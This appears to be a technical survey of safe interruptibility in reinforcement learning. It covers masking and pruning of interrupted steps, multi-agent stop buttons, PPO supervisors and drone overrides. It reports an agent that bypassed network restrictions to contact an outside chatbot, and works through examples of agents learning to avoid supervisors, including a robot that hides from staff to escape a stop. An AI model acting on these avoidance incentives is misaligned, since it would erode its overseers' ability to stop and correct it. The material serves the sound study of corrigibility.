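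Later systems filter runs from agents that use tools over several turns. *Video-o3* (2026) gives no weight to a run that exceeds its turn or length limit. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also filters out runs that never produce a final answer, partly to avoid discouraging long exploration.

A cut-off run can still affect learning after it is filtered out. The formula in *Video-o3* includes every run in the group's average and applies the mask only afterwards, so the model learns nothing directly from a cut-off run, but that run changes what the model learns from the others. Suppose that in a group of four, two correct runs score 1, a wrong run scores 0, and a cut-off run also scores 0. The correct runs each get a weight of +1 and the wrong one gets −1. Removing the cut-off run before taking the average would change these weights to +0.71 and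 −1.41.

Filtering can also produce the selection bias that deletion causes elsewhere. If a long-winded approach either succeeds or reaches the length limit, filtering removes its failures and leaves only the successes. Consistent with this, *VL Norm* (2025) found that filtering led to the longest answers of all the methods it compared on a small model solving an arithmetic puzzle. This is probably because the model wasn't penalized for answers over the limit.

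Whether this does any harm depends on how many of the cut-off answers would have been right. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a run with a limit of about 8,000 tokens that at first cut off roughly 40% of answers, many of which may have been on the right track. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared training with and without filtering out cut-off answers as the limit rose. Filtering helped at 8,000 tokens, helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, the model did better without it. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) suggests this is because most answers that still run over a generous limit are unproductive, so deleting them hides real failures.

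Other systems let the model finish its answer. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) pauses long answers, updates the model and then resumes each answer from the text already written. This is much easier with text than with a robot, because the software can store the exact state and doesn't need to simulate the world. However, two versions of the model have then written each resumed answer, so the update needs a correction for the part the older version wrote. According to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), some methods leave that part out of the update altogether.

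A length limit resembles an operator's stop only in that it ends the episode early. Nobody watches the answer and decides to end it, and the model has no stop signal to obey or ignore, so the response probability θ has no counterpart. The falling share of cut-off answers in *PAEC* shows that a model can learn to avoid truncation when truncation lowers its reward, but it is not evidence that the model would resist a person trying to stop it.

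### Pausing a whole training job

Pausing the entire training job is a different case, because the agent stops learning as well as acting. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was holding back its largest planned run.

Another pause followed in September, after an agent in an offline search exercise bypassed its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, staff stopped that run manually two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers this pause, which lasted from 20 September to 1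 October.

While a training job is paused, the model takes no actions and its parameters do not change. If the software saves the job's full state and the environment pauses too, the next update is the same as it would have been without the pause, and the model loses no reward. OpenAI changed the environments during its pauses by isolating them more tightly from the internet, and those changes can affect what a model learns afterwards.

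A shutdown can still affect the episode in progress when the job stops. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the system marks the job as terminated and refuses its later requests for output. This leaves any episode in progress unfinished. If developers later restart the training and their code scores that episode as a failure, the code records the halt as a termination in the data. Resuming the episode from its saved state would avoid this.

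For the September run, neither deleting the episode nor resuming it would be obviously right. Staff stopped that agent because of what it was doing, so the stop carried information about the task. Deleting the episode would spare the model any penalty for probing the network, and resuming it would let the probing continue. The developers would have to score the behaviour separately from the stop.

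## Training several agents that can each be interrupted

In the example of the two self-driving cars, nobody ever interrupts Bob's car, but it learns the dangerous habit of following Adam's car too closely, because Adam does not dare to brake when Bob is right behind him. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that giving each car an update rule that ignores interruptions, such as Q-learning, would not prevent this, because each car also learns from what happens to the other.

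### Why protecting each car separately fails

Suppose Bob's car chooses at each step whether to be near Adam's car or far from it at the next step. Its reward per step is 1 at full speed and 0.4 when Adam brakes, minus 0.2 if it is near. Adam tries to brake whenever Bob's car is far away, and each attempt succeeds with probability θ. Bob's car then averages 1 − 0.6θ per step if it stays far away and 0.8 if it stays near. Staying far away is better without interruptions, but staying near is better once θ exceeds one third. At θ = 0.9, staying far away averages 0.46.

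Q-learning protects an agent from overrides of its own actions, because the update credits whatever action the agent executed. Bob's car is not overridden, but Adam's braking affects the rewards and next states it observes, and its update rule treats these as normal road conditions. The single-agent proof assumed that rewards and next states do not depend on θ once the state and the agent's action are known. This is false for Bob's car, which gets less reward for keeping its distance the more reliably Adam's car follows his overrides.

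### Agents that see everyone's actions

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, distinguished two ways for a group of agents to use Q-learning. A *joint action learner* keeps a Q-value for every combination of the agents' actions. An *independent learner* keeps Q-values only for its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment.

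Joint action learners with a neutral update rule have dynamic safe interruptibility if their exploration rate is compatible with interruptions (Theorem 2 of the 2017 paper). The proof of the update condition is the same as for a single agent, except that it conditions on every agent's executed action. The update formula does not use θ, and an interruption can affect the reward and next state only by changing an agent's action. Therefore, once all the executed actions are known, θ does not affect what any agent learns from the step.

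If Bob's car is a joint action learner, it keeps separate values for being far away when Adam's car drives on and when Adam's car brakes. When Adam brakes more often, Bob's car updates the second value more often, but neither value changes in the long run. The Q-learning update also uses the value of the best joint action in the next state, which is the one where Adam's car drives on. Bob's car therefore values staying far away at 1 per step and staying near at 0.8, whatever θ is, so it keeps its distance.

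This protection requires every agent to observe what every other agent did at each step. Brake lights might be enough for two cars, but in other systems several actions look the same to an observer. The tables also grow quickly with the number of agents. If each agent has five actions, an independent learner needs five values per state, while a joint action learner needs 25 with two agents and 9,765,625 with ten. In the 2017 model, both kinds of learner observe the state of the whole system, so independent learners save space only by leaving out the other agents' actions.

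Designers have little other reason to use the larger tables, at least in simple games. Claus and Boutilier found that joint action learners coordinated only slightly better than independent learners over 100 trials of a game in which two agents earned a reward of 10 for making matching choices.

### How a correct table can still lead to a biased choice

An agent cannot choose its action from a table of joint actions alone, because it controls only its own part of the joint action. The joint action learners in the 1998 paper count how often each of the other agents has taken each action, treat these frequencies as probabilities, and choose the action with the highest expected value.

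Interruptions can bias these counts. Suppose agents A and B play the matching game, where both earn 1 if they make the same choice. Without interruptions, B chooses 0 in 90% of rounds, so A expects 0.9 from choosing 0. If operators constantly signal B to play 1 and B obeys with probability 0.9, B plays 0 in only 9% of rounds, so A expects 0.91 from choosing 1. A now chooses 1 instead of 0, although its Q-values are the same in both cases.

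The basic update condition doesn't rule this out, because it covers only Q-values. The extended condition covers every quantity the policy depends on, so it would rule out such counts. A designer could satisfy it by having A count only the rounds in which B chose its own action.

In their published conclusion, El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest *minimax* instead, which picks the action whose worst possible outcome is best. An agent using it doesn't need to predict what the others will do. Minimax works for Bob's car because the worst case is that Adam's car brakes, and then staying far away earns 0.4 while staying near earns 0.2. It works badly in the matching game, where the worst outcome of either action is 0, so two minimax agents would have no reason to prefer one over the other. If they chose at random, they would match only half the time.

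### Agents that see only their own actions

Independent learners are common in practice because they take less computation to train. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that these learners often reach a good result together but are not guaranteed to. They prove, using the matching game, that independent Q-learners do not have dynamic safe interruptibility (Theorem 3).

In the proof, operators signal both agents in every round. A's interruption policy is to play 0, B's is to play 1, and each obeys with probability θ. The discount factor is 0, so only the immediate reward counts. B currently has a higher Q-value for 1 than for 0. It therefore plays 0 only if it ignores the signal, explores, and happens to pick 0:

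P(B plays 0) = (1 − θ) × ε/2

When A plays 0, this is also the probability that A earns a reward. With an exploration rate ε of 0.2, the probability is 0.10 without interruptions, 0.05 when θ is 0.5, and 0.01 when θ is 0.9. A's estimate for action 0 moves up towards 1 after a reward and down towards 0 otherwise. The probabilities of these two updates depend on θ even when both agents' Q-values and A's action are fixed, which violates the update condition.

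Claus and Boutilier found that uninterrupted learners of both kinds settle on an equilibrium in cooperative repeated games like this one. El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that independent learners may not reach one if they are interrupted. Theorem 3 shows only that interruptions change single updates, but we can check the conclusion by following the game further.

If the exploration rate stays at 0.2, then once θ is above 4/9, B plays 1 more than half the time, whatever B prefers, so A learns to prefer 1. Likewise, A plays 0 more than half the time, so B learns to prefer 0. Each agent has adapted to the other's interruption policy. If the operators now stopped interrupting, the agents would match in only 18% of rounds until they relearned, whereas a coordinated pair with the same exploration rate matches in 82%. Both definitions require θ to rise towards 1, so under constant interruption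 θ would eventually pass 4/9.

### A shared signal and pruning

El Mhamdi and colleagues add a signal that tells every agent, at the end of each step and before it updates, whether any agent was interrupted during that step. The system then deletes every interrupted step from all the agents' data, which is called *pruning*. The signal shows only actual overrides, so a step in which an agent ignored the button stays in the data.

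In the matching game, B ignores its signal with probability 1 − θ, and it both ignores its signal and plays 0 with probability (1 − θ) × 0.10. Dividing the second probability by the first shows that B plays 0 with probability 0.10 in the rounds where it was not interrupted, the same as without a stop button.

| θ | Chance that 0 earns a reward for A, all rounds kept | Same chance after pruning | Share of rounds left |
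|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1% |

Lemma 1 extends this to any finite environment. It states that in the pruned data, the reward and next state that follow an agent's own action do not depend on θ, given the state and everyone's Q-values. Let aᵢ be the action of agent i. By the definition of conditional probability, and with the Q-values left out of the notation,

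P(r, s′ | s, aᵢ, step kept) = P(r, s′, step kept | s, aᵢ) / P(step kept | s, aᵢ)

The next step splits the top of the fraction according to what the other agents did:

P(r, s′, step kept | s, aᵢ) = P(step kept | s, aᵢ) × Σ P(a | s, aᵢ, step kept) × P(r, s′ | s, a)

The sum runs over all joint actions a in which agent i takes aᵢ. The last factor does not mention whether the step was kept because of Lemma 2, which states that an interruption gives no further information about the outcome once the joint action is known. The probability of keeping the step then cancels, leaving

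P(r, s′ | s, aᵢ, step kept) = Σ P(a | s, aᵢ, step kept) × P(r, s′ | s, a)

The first factor is the probability of the other agents' actions when nobody overrides them. In that case they follow their base policies, which depend on the state and their Q-values but not on θ. The second factor describes the environment and does not contain θ either. The agent therefore learns from the same probabilities as in a group without stop buttons.

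A reviewer of the paper by El Mhamdi and colleagues objected that the probability of keeping a step depends on the joint action and so cannot be moved outside the sum. The objection doesn't affect the proof in the appendix, which uses the probability of each joint action conditional on the step being kept.

Theorem 4 uses Lemma 1 to show that independent learners with pruning have dynamic safe interruptibility if their update rule is neutral and they explore enough. The proof that they explore enough uses only steps in which every agent ignores its interruption signal, so the pruned data still include every action in every state.

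This kind of deletion avoids the bias described in *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, where the system deleted whole episodes because of how an action had turned out. Here, the decision to interrupt comes before the outcome, and the system deletes only the interrupted step.

Pruning removes the steps in which Adam brakes, so Bob's car no longer learns that keeping its distance leads to delays. However, the cars may still be moving slowly after Adam releases the brake, and those steps stay in the data. They bring back some of the bias only if the state doesn't include speed, because their low rewards then reduce the value the car learns for keeping its distance.

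### What pruning costs

If operators signal all m agents at every step, the share of data left is (1 − θ)ᵐ. On the logarithmic schedule with c′ = 1, two agents at step one million keep about 0.5% of their steps, and ten agents keep about four in a trillion. Real operators interrupt much less often, but interrupting any one agent still deletes that step from every agent's data.

One of the reviewers called pruning "overly strong", and the proof suggests a milder version. An agent that records its own executed action needs to delete only the steps in which another agent was interrupted. The signal would then have to identify which agent was interrupted. Adam's car could keep every step, because nobody interrupts Bob's. Each agent in the matching game would keep 10% of rounds at θ = 0.9 instead of 1%. A group of ten under constant interruption would still have hardly any data left.

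The same reviewer asked what would happen if the agents shared a model of the interruptions. In the matching game, A could divide each reward for playing 0 by 1 − θ, which turns the average of 0.01 back into 0.10. This correction works because B's interruption policy never plays 0. A could then use all its data, but a single reward would count as 10 when θ is 0.9. The update would also no longer be neutral, because it would depend on θ.

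The signal may be the greatest obstacle. Another reviewer pointed out that cars of different brands may not exchange information. In the conclusion of the published paper, El Mhamdi and colleagues accept that the cars would need common rules for communication, and that safe interruptibility may not be achievable for agents that do not communicate at all. Theorem 3 shows only that independent Q-learning fails without a signal, which leaves open whether some other useful learning method could succeed.

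### Overseers who react to what an agent is about to do

Lemma 1 requires the decision to interrupt to be independent of the action the agent would have chosen. The 2017 scheme ensures this because each agent reads the state of the button before choosing an action. Many real overseers decide whether to intervene only after seeing the action an agent has chosen. For example, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Ehlers and colleagues, 2021) describes software "shields" that check a group's joint action during learning and correct it if it is unsafe.

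The following test of Lemma 1 is an inference from the definitions, not a published result. Suppose an overseer always lets B play 1, but changes a proposed 0 into a 1 with probability θ. B still prefers 1 and explores at a rate of 0.2, and nobody interrupts A. B then proposes 0 in 10% of rounds, and a fraction 1 − θ of these survive. After pruning,

P(B plays 0 | round kept) = 0.10 × (1 − θ) / [0.10 × (1 − θ) + 0.90]

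This is 0.10 without interruptions, 0.053 when θ is 0.5, and 0.011 when θ is 0.9. Pruning corrects almost nothing, because it deletes rounds in which B's base policy chose 0. Lemma 2 still holds, since the reward depends only on the actions taken. But the proof of Lemma 1 fails at its last step, because the actions in the remaining rounds no longer follow B's base policy.

A designer could repair this by randomly deciding before each step whether B will obey the overseer if the overseer intervenes. The system would then delete every step in which B was going to obey, including those in which the overseer did nothing. In the remaining steps B follows its base policy, and the probability returns to 0.10. However, the agents lose most of their data even if the overseer rarely intervenes.

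Joint action learners do not need this repair if they record the executed joint action. For a given state and joint action, the probabilities of the reward and next state are the same whether an overseer reacted to the button, the state or the proposal. An overseer who reacts to proposals is therefore a good reason to use joint action learners in a small group, despite their larger tables.

The repair is also useless for a shield that must block every unsafe action, because B can never ignore such a shield. If A learns independently, it then learns to work with a shielded partner. That is the right thing to learn if the shield will stay in place after training, and the designer then has no reason to prune. But A's values will be wrong if someone later removes the shield.

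### Malicious operators

Adam might brake on purpose to teach Bob's car to drive dangerously. El Mhamdi and colleagues claim that their definition makes learning systems resilient to "Byzantine operators", a term from distributed computing for participants that may behave arbitrarily badly.

Much of the claim is justified for operators who can only press the button and choose what the agent does while interrupted. The update condition must hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy, including the most harmful ones, so Adam can't make a protected car learn a false value for keeping its distance, no matter when he brakes.

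An operator can still affect how often the agents experience each situation. In the matching game, for example, operators who often force two joint action learners to play 1 at the same time can lead the pair to settle on that equilibrium, even though every update is correct. Pruning would prevent this manipulation by deleting the forced rounds, but a malicious operator could then interrupt constantly and leave the group with almost nothing to learn from. The exploration condition guarantees only that the agents will learn enough eventually.

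Pruning also requires an accurate interruption signal. If an operator can hide interruptions, A's data in the matching game again show a reward for 0 only 1% of the time at θ = 0.9. False alarms are just as harmful. According to the appendix to the 2017 paper, if any step could be labelled as interrupted, deleting every move into a particular state would make the agents learn that the state is unreachable. An operator who can raise the signal after seeing the outcome could do this. Theorem 4 does not cover such behaviour, even though it is "arbitrarily bad" in the ordinary sense.

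The definition also does not protect against the override itself. A malicious operator who takes control of a car can crash it without teaching it anything. Conrad and colleagues list malicious interference as a possible cause of an override. The collisions they found after control returned required no further learning.

A year after the original paper, three of its four authors joined Åslund to study adversaries, meaning third parties who corrupt what the agent perceives or influence the operator. For example, an adversary might add faster music to a car's playlist so that the driver is less inclined to slow down. Åslund and colleagues write that none of the earlier frameworks, including the 2017 one, assume an adversary. They study one agent, one operator and one adversary, and leave larger groups to future work, including how many copies of the operator are needed to withstand an adversary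 with a given amount of computing power.

### Experiments and later work

The 2017 paper proves theorems and reports no experiments. The matching game is small enough to check by hand, but the proofs don't establish how quickly a group of agents would learn a realistic task with pruning, or how large the bias would be without pruning when interruptions are rare.

Later research on groups of agents has mostly addressed neighbouring problems. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested overrides during learning, using either one shield for the whole group or several that each monitored some of the agents. Both designs kept the agents safe without making the learned policies worse, and using several shields worked better for larger groups. But good performance under a shield does not show whether the agents would have learned the same values without it, which is what Theorems 2 to 4 are about.

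In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) extend the off-switch game to two agents, each of which can act directly or hand its choice to a human. They call the system corrigible if the only equilibrium is for both agents to hand over their choices. Whether the system is corrigible depends on how rational the agents believe the human to be and which game they think they are playing. When the agents are unsure whether their interests conflict, an agent can become more willing to accept supervision as the human becomes less rational, which is surprising given the single-agent game. The agents in this model calculate their strategies rather than learn them, and Dable-Heath and colleagues leave the effect of learning to future work.

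Agents that delegate work raise a more practical difficulty. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper on the risks of large networks of AI agents, recommends that any mechanism for stopping an agent also track the tasks that agent has started or handed to others, so that overseers can stop those too. It also calls for a safe way to resume if the interruption proves unnecessary. The 2017 model does not include delegation, since each override lasts one step and affects one agent's action. If a stopped agent's subtasks continue elsewhere, marking only the original stop would leave their effects in the other agents' data. To prune correctly, the system would also have to flag the interrupted subtasks.

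## Applying the property to neural networks

A robot that learns from camera images almost never sees the same image twice, so a table with one entry per state is useless. Engineers instead use a *neural network*, a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an observation into Q-values or action probabilities. The guarantees for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a table. The proof by El Mhamdi and colleagues relies directly on the fact that "only one entry is updated per step", but a single update to a network changes the estimates for many states.

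### Why the number of visits starts to matter

If a network learns by Q-learning from its latest experience, the response probability θ does not affect how its weights change, given the current weights, the state and the executed action. But with a network, θ can affect which weights it settles on.

For the robot whose interruption policy sends it back to its dock, suppose moving is worth 0 near the dock and 1 at the far end of the building, and standing still is worth 0.3 in both places. A very crude network that cannot distinguish the two places has only one estimate of the value of moving. Each attempt near the dock lowers the estimate and each attempt at the far end raises it, so it settles at the average value over all attempts.

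Without interruptions, the robot divides its time equally between the two places, the estimate settles at 0.5, and the robot moves. With interruptions, it spends 80% of its time near the dock. The estimate falls to 0.2, and the robot stands still even at the far end, where moving is much better. A table would store 0 and 1 in separate entries, so how often the robot visited each place would not change them.

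Real networks can usually distinguish a dock from a corridor, but they still share weights between similar states. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may "overfit" the states that interruptions push agents into, fitting them at the expense of others.

### Choosing which experiences to replay

Many neural-network learners keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past experiences that they sample at random for each update. Interruptions affect what is in the buffer, so two agents with the same Q-values, state and action can make different updates if operators stopped one of them more often in the past. This violates the update condition as literally stated, even for an agent that stores its Q-values in a table. An evaluator comparing updates therefore also has to hold the buffer's contents fixed.

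El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest drawing more often on experiences from times when the agents "have not been interrupted for a long time". They think this is likely to solve the overfitting problem, but they did not test it.

To see how this might work, suppose the dock robot takes ten steps of its own between stops, the first eight near the dock and the last two at the far end. If the system replays all ten equally, the estimate for moving is 0.2. If it skips the first five, three near the dock and two at the far end remain, so the estimate rises to 0.4 and the robot moves again. Skipping six gives 0.5, the uninterrupted value, but skipping eight gives 1, which is too high. The designer therefore needs to know how long an interruption keeps affecting the agent's position.

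This rule selects experiences by what happened before them, so it avoids the bias of deleting interrupted episodes. Also skipping the steps just before an interruption would bring that bias back, because operators often intervene when something has gone wrong.

Later work on replaying human takeovers has mostly pursued the opposite aim. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) gives extra weight to the steps that a human controlled. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) also raises their share of the training data. Of the storage-saving methods it compared, the one that kept the most human interventions also made learning more efficient.

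Other methods include takeovers in the reward. According to *UniIntervene++*, RLIF gives the robot a negative reward whenever a takeover begins. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies this kind of learning with emergency stops and trains policies to avoid them. These methods treat a takeover as evidence of a mistake, which is useful when the robot has made one, but they violate safe interruptibility by design.

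*Q-OIL* (2026) treats interventions as a bonus that encourages exploration, but keeps the bonus from spreading to states where nobody intervened. The bonus still makes the robot's values depend on interventions, but a designer who wanted safe interruptibility would also need to stop an interruption's effects from spreading through a network.

### Crediting the policy only for its own steps

Robots often choose from a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles. Engineers commonly train them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. A critic network predicts future reward, and the *advantage* of an action is how much better it turned out than the critic predicted. PPO makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

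When a supervisor overrides an action, the designer must decide what PPO learns from that step. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list four options for what to record: the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action, or both of the last two. Recording the executed action protects Q-learning, but it suits PPO less well because PPO is designed to learn from actions chosen by its current policy.

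In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents, most of them alongside software that overrode unsafe actions. In almost all the PPO experiments, recording the executed action instead of the one the agent proposed prevented the policy from improving. In one version of a simulated spacecraft-docking task, none of the agents trained this way docked. Agents that recorded the proposed action docked in 83% of trials, even with the overrides switched off.

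A different drawback of recording proposals is that the policy gets credit for what the override achieved. With another override mechanism, agents trained this way docked in 92% of trials when overrides were available but in only 34% without them. Hamilton and colleagues found that whether an agent came to depend on the overrides varied with the random seed used in training.

*Masking* avoids both problems by leaving the supervisor's steps out of the policy update. The probability of a whole run is a product of the probabilities of each action and each response from the environment. Only the policy's own actions have probabilities that depend on its weights, so the other factors disappear from the gradient:

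gradient of log P(run) = Σ gradient of log π(a | s), summed over the policy's own steps

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) prove in *SafeExplorer* that a masked gradient is, on average, the correct gradient of the total reward the policy collects with a supervisor in place. The proof covers any fixed supervisor that takes over in a fixed set of states.

The proof does not use the supervisor's action probabilities. Importance weighting requires them, and it fails when a supervisor always gives one exact command from a continuous range, because there is then no probability density to divide by. In the reported measurements, gradient variance was also up to 13 orders of magnitude higher with importance weighting than with masking.

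Masking leaves the policy with nothing to learn from in states where supervisors always take over. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) notes that the policy can remain unreliable in those states, and describes the common remedy of training it to imitate the supervisor. Daneshmand and colleagues train the policy to imitate only successful takeovers, which substantially raised the reward of two of their three simulated robots. Imitation makes sense when the supervisor is a controller that restores the robot's balance, but if the interruption policy is to stand still, imitation would teach the robot to stop by itself.

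### What leaks through the value estimate

Masking removes direct credit for the supervisor's steps, but the results of those steps still affect earlier choices. Suppose a policy chooses L and R equally often. R leads to a reward of 0.6. L leads to a state worth 1, but the supervisor takes over in 80% of visits to it and reduces the reward to 0.

| | Without interruptions | With interruptions |
|---|---|---|
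| Average reward after L | 1 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 |
| Average reward after R | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Critic's prediction at the start | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Advantage of L | +0.2 | −0.2 |

Every interrupted step is masked, but the step where the policy chose L stays in the update because the policy itself made that choice. PPO then makes L less likely, and the policy learns to avoid the supervisors. If they signal on every visit, the 80% corresponds to a θ of 0.8, and L's advantage is negative when θ is above 0.4.

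This is consistent with the proof by Daneshmand and colleagues, because R does earn more while the supervisors are there. They expect their supervisor to stay in place after training, so this is a reasonable goal for them, but it is the wrong goal for a robot that will later work without supervision.

Daneshmand and colleagues also bound the difference between the reward with and without takeovers:

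difference ≤ 2 × r_max × β / (1 − γ)²

Here r_max is the largest possible reward per step, and β is the discounted share of time the policy would spend in the takeover states if it acted alone. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is informative only when β is below 1%, because above that it exceeds the largest possible difference.

Replacing the critic's estimate during a takeover with a more accurate one still gives the policy a reason to avoid takeovers. If the supervisor returns control after k steps, the value at the start of the takeover is γᵏ times the value of the state where the policy resumes. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a 50-step takeover reduces the value to 61% of what it would otherwise be.

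A designer could stop the leak by treating each takeover as a truncation, bootstrapping from the state where the supervisor took over, and training the critic only on the policy's own steps. In the example, the critic would learn from the uninterrupted fifth of visits that the state after L is worth 1. Every choice of L would then have a target of 1, and its advantage would return to +0.2. This remedy is an inference from the bootstrapping rule for time limits, and neither Daneshmand's team nor Conrad's uses it. It needs some uninterrupted visits, and it can fail if supervisors see the proposed action before deciding whether to intervene.

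*Guided-RLVR* (2026) describes a similar case in language-model training, where a controller steers the model's answers by inserting particular tokens. Masking those positions lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 65.6 to 63.8. The masking did not remove the controller's influence, because the model still learned from the text it wrote in response to the inserted tokens.

### Returning control to a drone

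An override can also disturb a network that has finished learning if it has a memory. The drones simulated by Conrad and colleagues use a *recurrent* network, which carries numbers from one step to the next and updates them with each observation. The drones need this memory because each one tracks at most three of the ten other aircraft around it and sees its destination for only five steps in every 45. A network without memory reached the destination in about 10% of flights, even with three other aircraft instead of ten.

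During an override, the memory keeps updating while the drone makes manoeuvres that its policy did not choose. When control returns to the policy, it has to continue from that altered memory. Conrad and colleagues trained all their policies with masked PPO, and by the later stages of training about half the flights included an override.

They measured the effect by running each flight twice from the same random seed, once without an override and once with an override of one or two seconds, using 500 pairs for each setting. A pair counted as a post-handback collision if the drone crashed only in the interrupted run, and as a lost mission if it failed only in that run. They excluded pairs with a crash during the override or within 15 steps of handback, since the supervisor might have caused it. With the standard recurrent policy, the rates were 0.15 for collisions and 0.23 for lost missions.

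These figures may overstate the net harm. Any small change of course will turn some successes into failures and some failures into successes, and the measures count only the new failures.

#### Testing the memory separately

An override changes both the drone's position and its memory. To separate the two effects, Conrad and colleagues copied the memory the interrupted drone had at handback into the uninterrupted drone, without changing its position or current observation. Collisions rose by 4.6%, which they take as evidence that the altered memory can cause harm by itself.

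The transplanted memory came from a drone in a different place, so it could have misled the drone that received it even if it was accurate for the original one. The test therefore shows that the policy relies on its memory after handback, but not that the override damaged the memory.

Other evidence does suggest some damage. Conrad and colleagues used simple linear decoders to read facts such as position from the drone's memory. After an override, the decoders recovered less, especially about the past. The override caused 54% of missions to fail in the quarter of flights where decoding worsened most, compared with 39% in the quarter where it worsened least. The association remained after they accounted for how far the override had moved the drone.

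The disturbance also sustains itself. When both drones received identical observations after handback, their memories quickly became more alike. In actual flight they did so much more slowly, because different memories led to different commands, which led to different observations.

#### Long overrides and simple remedies

One long override did more harm than several short ones with the same total length.

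| Overrides in one flight | Total steps | Lost missions |
|---|---|---|
| Four of 5 steps | 20 | About 30% |
| Two of 10 steps | 20 | 37% |
| One of 20 steps | 20 | 48% |
| Three of 10 steps | 30 | About 35% |

The length of the longest override therefore predicted harm better than the total length of all overrides did. Conrad and colleagues suggest that short periods of normal control let the memory partly recover.

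Simple remedies did not work. Erasing the memory when control returned to the agent increased collisions, because it removed useful information about traffic and the destination. Freezing or hiding the observations during the override brought no reliable improvement.

#### Telling the policy about the override

Conrad and colleagues then gave the policy two extra inputs: a flag showing whether a supervisor had replaced its previous action, and the action the policy had proposed. They tried three designs. The *dual-feature* design processes these inputs separately from the ordinary observations, then feeds both into one memory. The *dual-memory* design keeps one memory for the extra inputs and another for the ordinary observations. In the *gated* design, the extra inputs strengthen, weaken or shift parts of the ordinary observations before they enter the memory.

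| Test | Standard policy | Informed designs |
|---|---|---|
| Override at a preset time: collisions after handback | 0.15 | 0.04–0.06 |
| Override at a preset time: lost missions | 0.23 | 0.07–0.14 |
| Override increasingly likely as traffic approaches: lost missions | 0.47 | 0.24–0.38 |
| Override by a human operator: lost missions | About 0.65 | 0.21–0.25 |

With preset overrides, the best results were reductions of 74% in collisions and 69% in lost missions. The advantage was less consistent when a supervisor intervened whenever another aircraft came within two metres. The dual-feature design then lost about 24% of missions and the gated design 29%, but the dual-memory design lost about 47%, little better than the standard policy.

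The simulation is two-dimensional, with simplified sensors and traffic, and the human test involved one operator and 40 flights per design. Conrad and colleagues also call for more training seeds, since a few runs may not be typical. They caution that a linear decoder can miss information still stored in the memory in another form.

For safe interruptibility, the study's most important gap is that it included no policy trained without overrides. The informed designs flew as well as the standard policy when nobody interrupted them, but the standard policy had also trained with overrides. The study therefore measures how well policies recover from an override, but cannot show whether overrides changed what they learned.

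### Knowing about interruptions without avoiding them

The flag, which records whether an override took place, helps the drone recover but also lets it respond to overrides. The extended update condition covers every quantity the policy depends on. The standard memory satisfies this condition because its next contents depend on its current contents and the drone's observations, which θ does not affect once the state and executed action are known. The informed memories crash least, but a strict reading of the condition rules them out because they include the flag, and the probability of an override given the executed action depends on θ.

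An agent has a reason to avoid interruptions only when its learning targets include the reward lost to them, as in the example with L and R. Information about an interruption does not give it that reason by itself. A Q-learner that observes the stop button still learns no preference between having it up or down, because its targets ignore overrides.

The critic used by Conrad and colleagues includes that cost because it learns from whole flights, including the steps the supervisor controls. The drones had little opportunity to act on it during training, because overrides came at random times regardless of traffic. In service, supervisors would step in when other aircraft came close, and a drone that was still learning could discover which manoeuvres prompt supervisors to intervene.

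Even random overrides can teach an informed policy something about supervision. No training flight contained more than one override, so a drone that remembered being overridden could learn that nobody would intervene again before it landed. Varying the number of overrides per flight would remove this clue. A designer could also combine an informed memory with a critic that treats overrides as truncations, though nobody has yet reported testing this combination. The policy could then use the flag to recover without learning that overrides reduce its reward.

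### Interruptions the agent knows are coming

The conflict is greater when the agent has to act before the interruption. In the 2 a.m. case that Orseau and Armstrong left open, the robot should accept being stopped for an hour but put its work in order first. The drones' flag would not help, because it signals an override only after the override has begun.

Suppose the robot is carrying a crate shortly before 2 a.m. It will lose 3 points when work resumes if it leaves the crate in the corridor, or 1 point if it puts the crate away first. The lost hour takes away 5 points. The robot could also avoid the stop entirely by hiding from the staff, which would lose it 0.5 points.

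| Choice | Ignores the stop | Counts every cost | Receives 5 points for the stop | Receives 6 points for the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep carrying | **0** | −8 | −3 | −2 |
| Put the crate away | −1 | −6 | −1 | **0** |
| Hide | −0.5 | **−0.5** | **−0.5** | −0.5 |

A robot that plans without considering the stop does not resist it, but has no reason to put the crate away beforehand. A robot that considers all the time and effort it would lose to the stop hides to avoid it. Compensating this robot for the lost hour is not enough, because hiding also saves it the effort of putting the crate away. It prepares for the stop and accepts it only if the compensation also covers that effort.

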